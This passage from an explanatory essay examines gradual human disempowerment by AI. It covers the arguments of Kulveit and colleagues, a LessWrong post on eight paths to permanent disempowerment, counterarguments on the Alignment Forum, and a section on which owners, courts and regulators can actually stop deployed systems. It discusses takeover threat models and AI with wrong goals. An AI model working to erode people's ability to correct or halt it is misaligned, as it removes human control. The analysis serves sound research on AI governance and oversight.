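1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but they do not do so automatically.
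2. People keep them on course deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
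6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect important outcomes, which might threaten even their survival.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need less tax from their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them. A state that drew most of its income from AI companies might behave the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could lose influence in this way even if each AI system followed its instructions. If so, an off switch on every system would not be enough, because switching off any one system would restore little human influence and its owner would bear the downsides.

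A post on the forum LessWrong, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, examines this possibility by assuming that even very powerful AI systems shut down when told to. It describes eight ways people could still lose control permanently. In one, society depends on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be catastrophic. In another, organizations that use their power to stop AI lose out to competitors that never do.

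The post compares the competitive problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two rival companies each earn 5 while both run a harmful system, and would each earn 8 if both stopped. A company that stops alone earns 1, while its rival earns 10. Each company therefore earns more by continuing whatever its rival does, 10 instead of 8 if the rival stops and 5 instead of 1 if the rival continues. Both keep their systems on and earn 5, although each has a switch that works perfectly. An enforceable agreement or a law could get both to stop and earn 8.

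*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, disputes several parts of the argument. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other assets, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their own power, and honest AI advisers could help them coordinate. On this view, the serious dangers are AI systems with the wrong goals and an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The notes give a guess that these are about ten times as likely as a scenario where AI systems are technically aligned with their owners' intentions and everyone still loses power.

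The reply about ownership is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing, as the notes acknowledge. The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that late control will still be practical, which Collingridge's dilemma gives reason to doubt. The withdrawn features support that assumption only for products that few people needed.

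Another question in the notes is whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. A well-aligned system might decide more competently and less selfishly than people do, and so increase their effective control over events. This is a fair challenge to anyone who measures control by how many decisions people make themselves. But the possibility of such a handover makes reversibility more important, since people could discover only afterward that the system was less well aligned than they had thought.

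In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. In them, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history suggests that people organize and resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt that this would be enough, because companies would use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion.

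Campaigns against algorithms are small examples of the opposition that Jedlička expects. Students protested against the British exam grades, home-care patients in Arkansas went to court, and Twitter's users tested its cropper themselves. Such opposition sometimes wins quickly, but its power over systems that many depend on is much less certain, since years of criticism have not persuaded the large platforms to stop ranking their feeds. Successful campaigns against single products are also weak evidence about whether a whole economy could reverse course.

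### Who holds the switch

One commenter on "The many paths to permanent disempowerment" objects that people may never have had the control they are supposedly losing. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens cannot reliably make a particular company stop running an AI model. So anyone who concludes that people kept control of a withdrawn feature should specify which people.

| Who can stop the system | Example | Main limitation |
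|---|---|---|
| The owner | Twitter's cropper | The owner may count only part of the harm |
| A user | The choice of an unprofiled feed in the EU | The system keeps running for everyone else |
| A court | The home-care algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho | Cases are slow and expensive |
| A regulator or legislature | California's order to Waymo | The order applies only within its jurisdiction |

The companies made the decision in all six withdrawals. Outsiders could embarrass them but had no power to stop the features. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale for such arrangements. It rates them "strong" if the law gives an outside authority the power to correct or halt a system and the authority has demonstrably used that power, and "strained" if corrections depend mainly on voluntary compliance or a company's internal procedures. All six withdrawals would probably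 count as strained, even though the features did stop. California's order to Waymo would rank much higher.

Withdrawal is fastest when a company switches off its own feature. Google turned off the image generator in Google Earth a day after announcing it, while the court cases that Johnson and colleagues examined took several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement over a home-care algorithm. New laws that ban a specific use take far less time and money than lawsuits, according to the same study. The city council of Somerville, Massachusetts, voted 11 to 0 to ban city employees from using facial recognition.

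Regulators can also keep a system off after its owner has stopped using it. The drugstore chain Rite Aid gave up facial recognition in 2020 after a Reuters investigation, but it could have brought the technology back until 2023, when the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using it for five years. Similarly, Pittsburgh's city council outlawed predictive policing in September 2020, after the city had ended its pilot.

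Outside authorities do not necessarily make better decisions than owners. They usually know less about how a system works, and a mistaken ban can cause harm, as a long ban on Waymo's freeway rides might if the cars are safer than human drivers. Outside authorities are most useful when an owner profits from a system that harms other people, because a fine or a ban makes the owner take into account harm it could otherwise ignore.

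People without formal power over a system need a dependable way to reach someone who has it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) calls this "authoritative corrigibility" and says it requires a way to record evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to act on it. The authority may keep the system as long as it documents its reasons and can revise the decision later.

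Jacky Alciné's complaint about Google Photos reached someone who could act on it only because a senior engineer answered him on Twitter. Zoom users noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one of their posts went viral. It then dealt with the post's author in a private call, which left everyone else unsure what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that system owners were less likely to resolve complaints or abandon a system when they handled the complaints privately.

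Even a successful court case may affect only one user of a system. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had severely cut, while hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, did not have to contribute. A vendor in that position can lose one customer and keep selling the same product to others.
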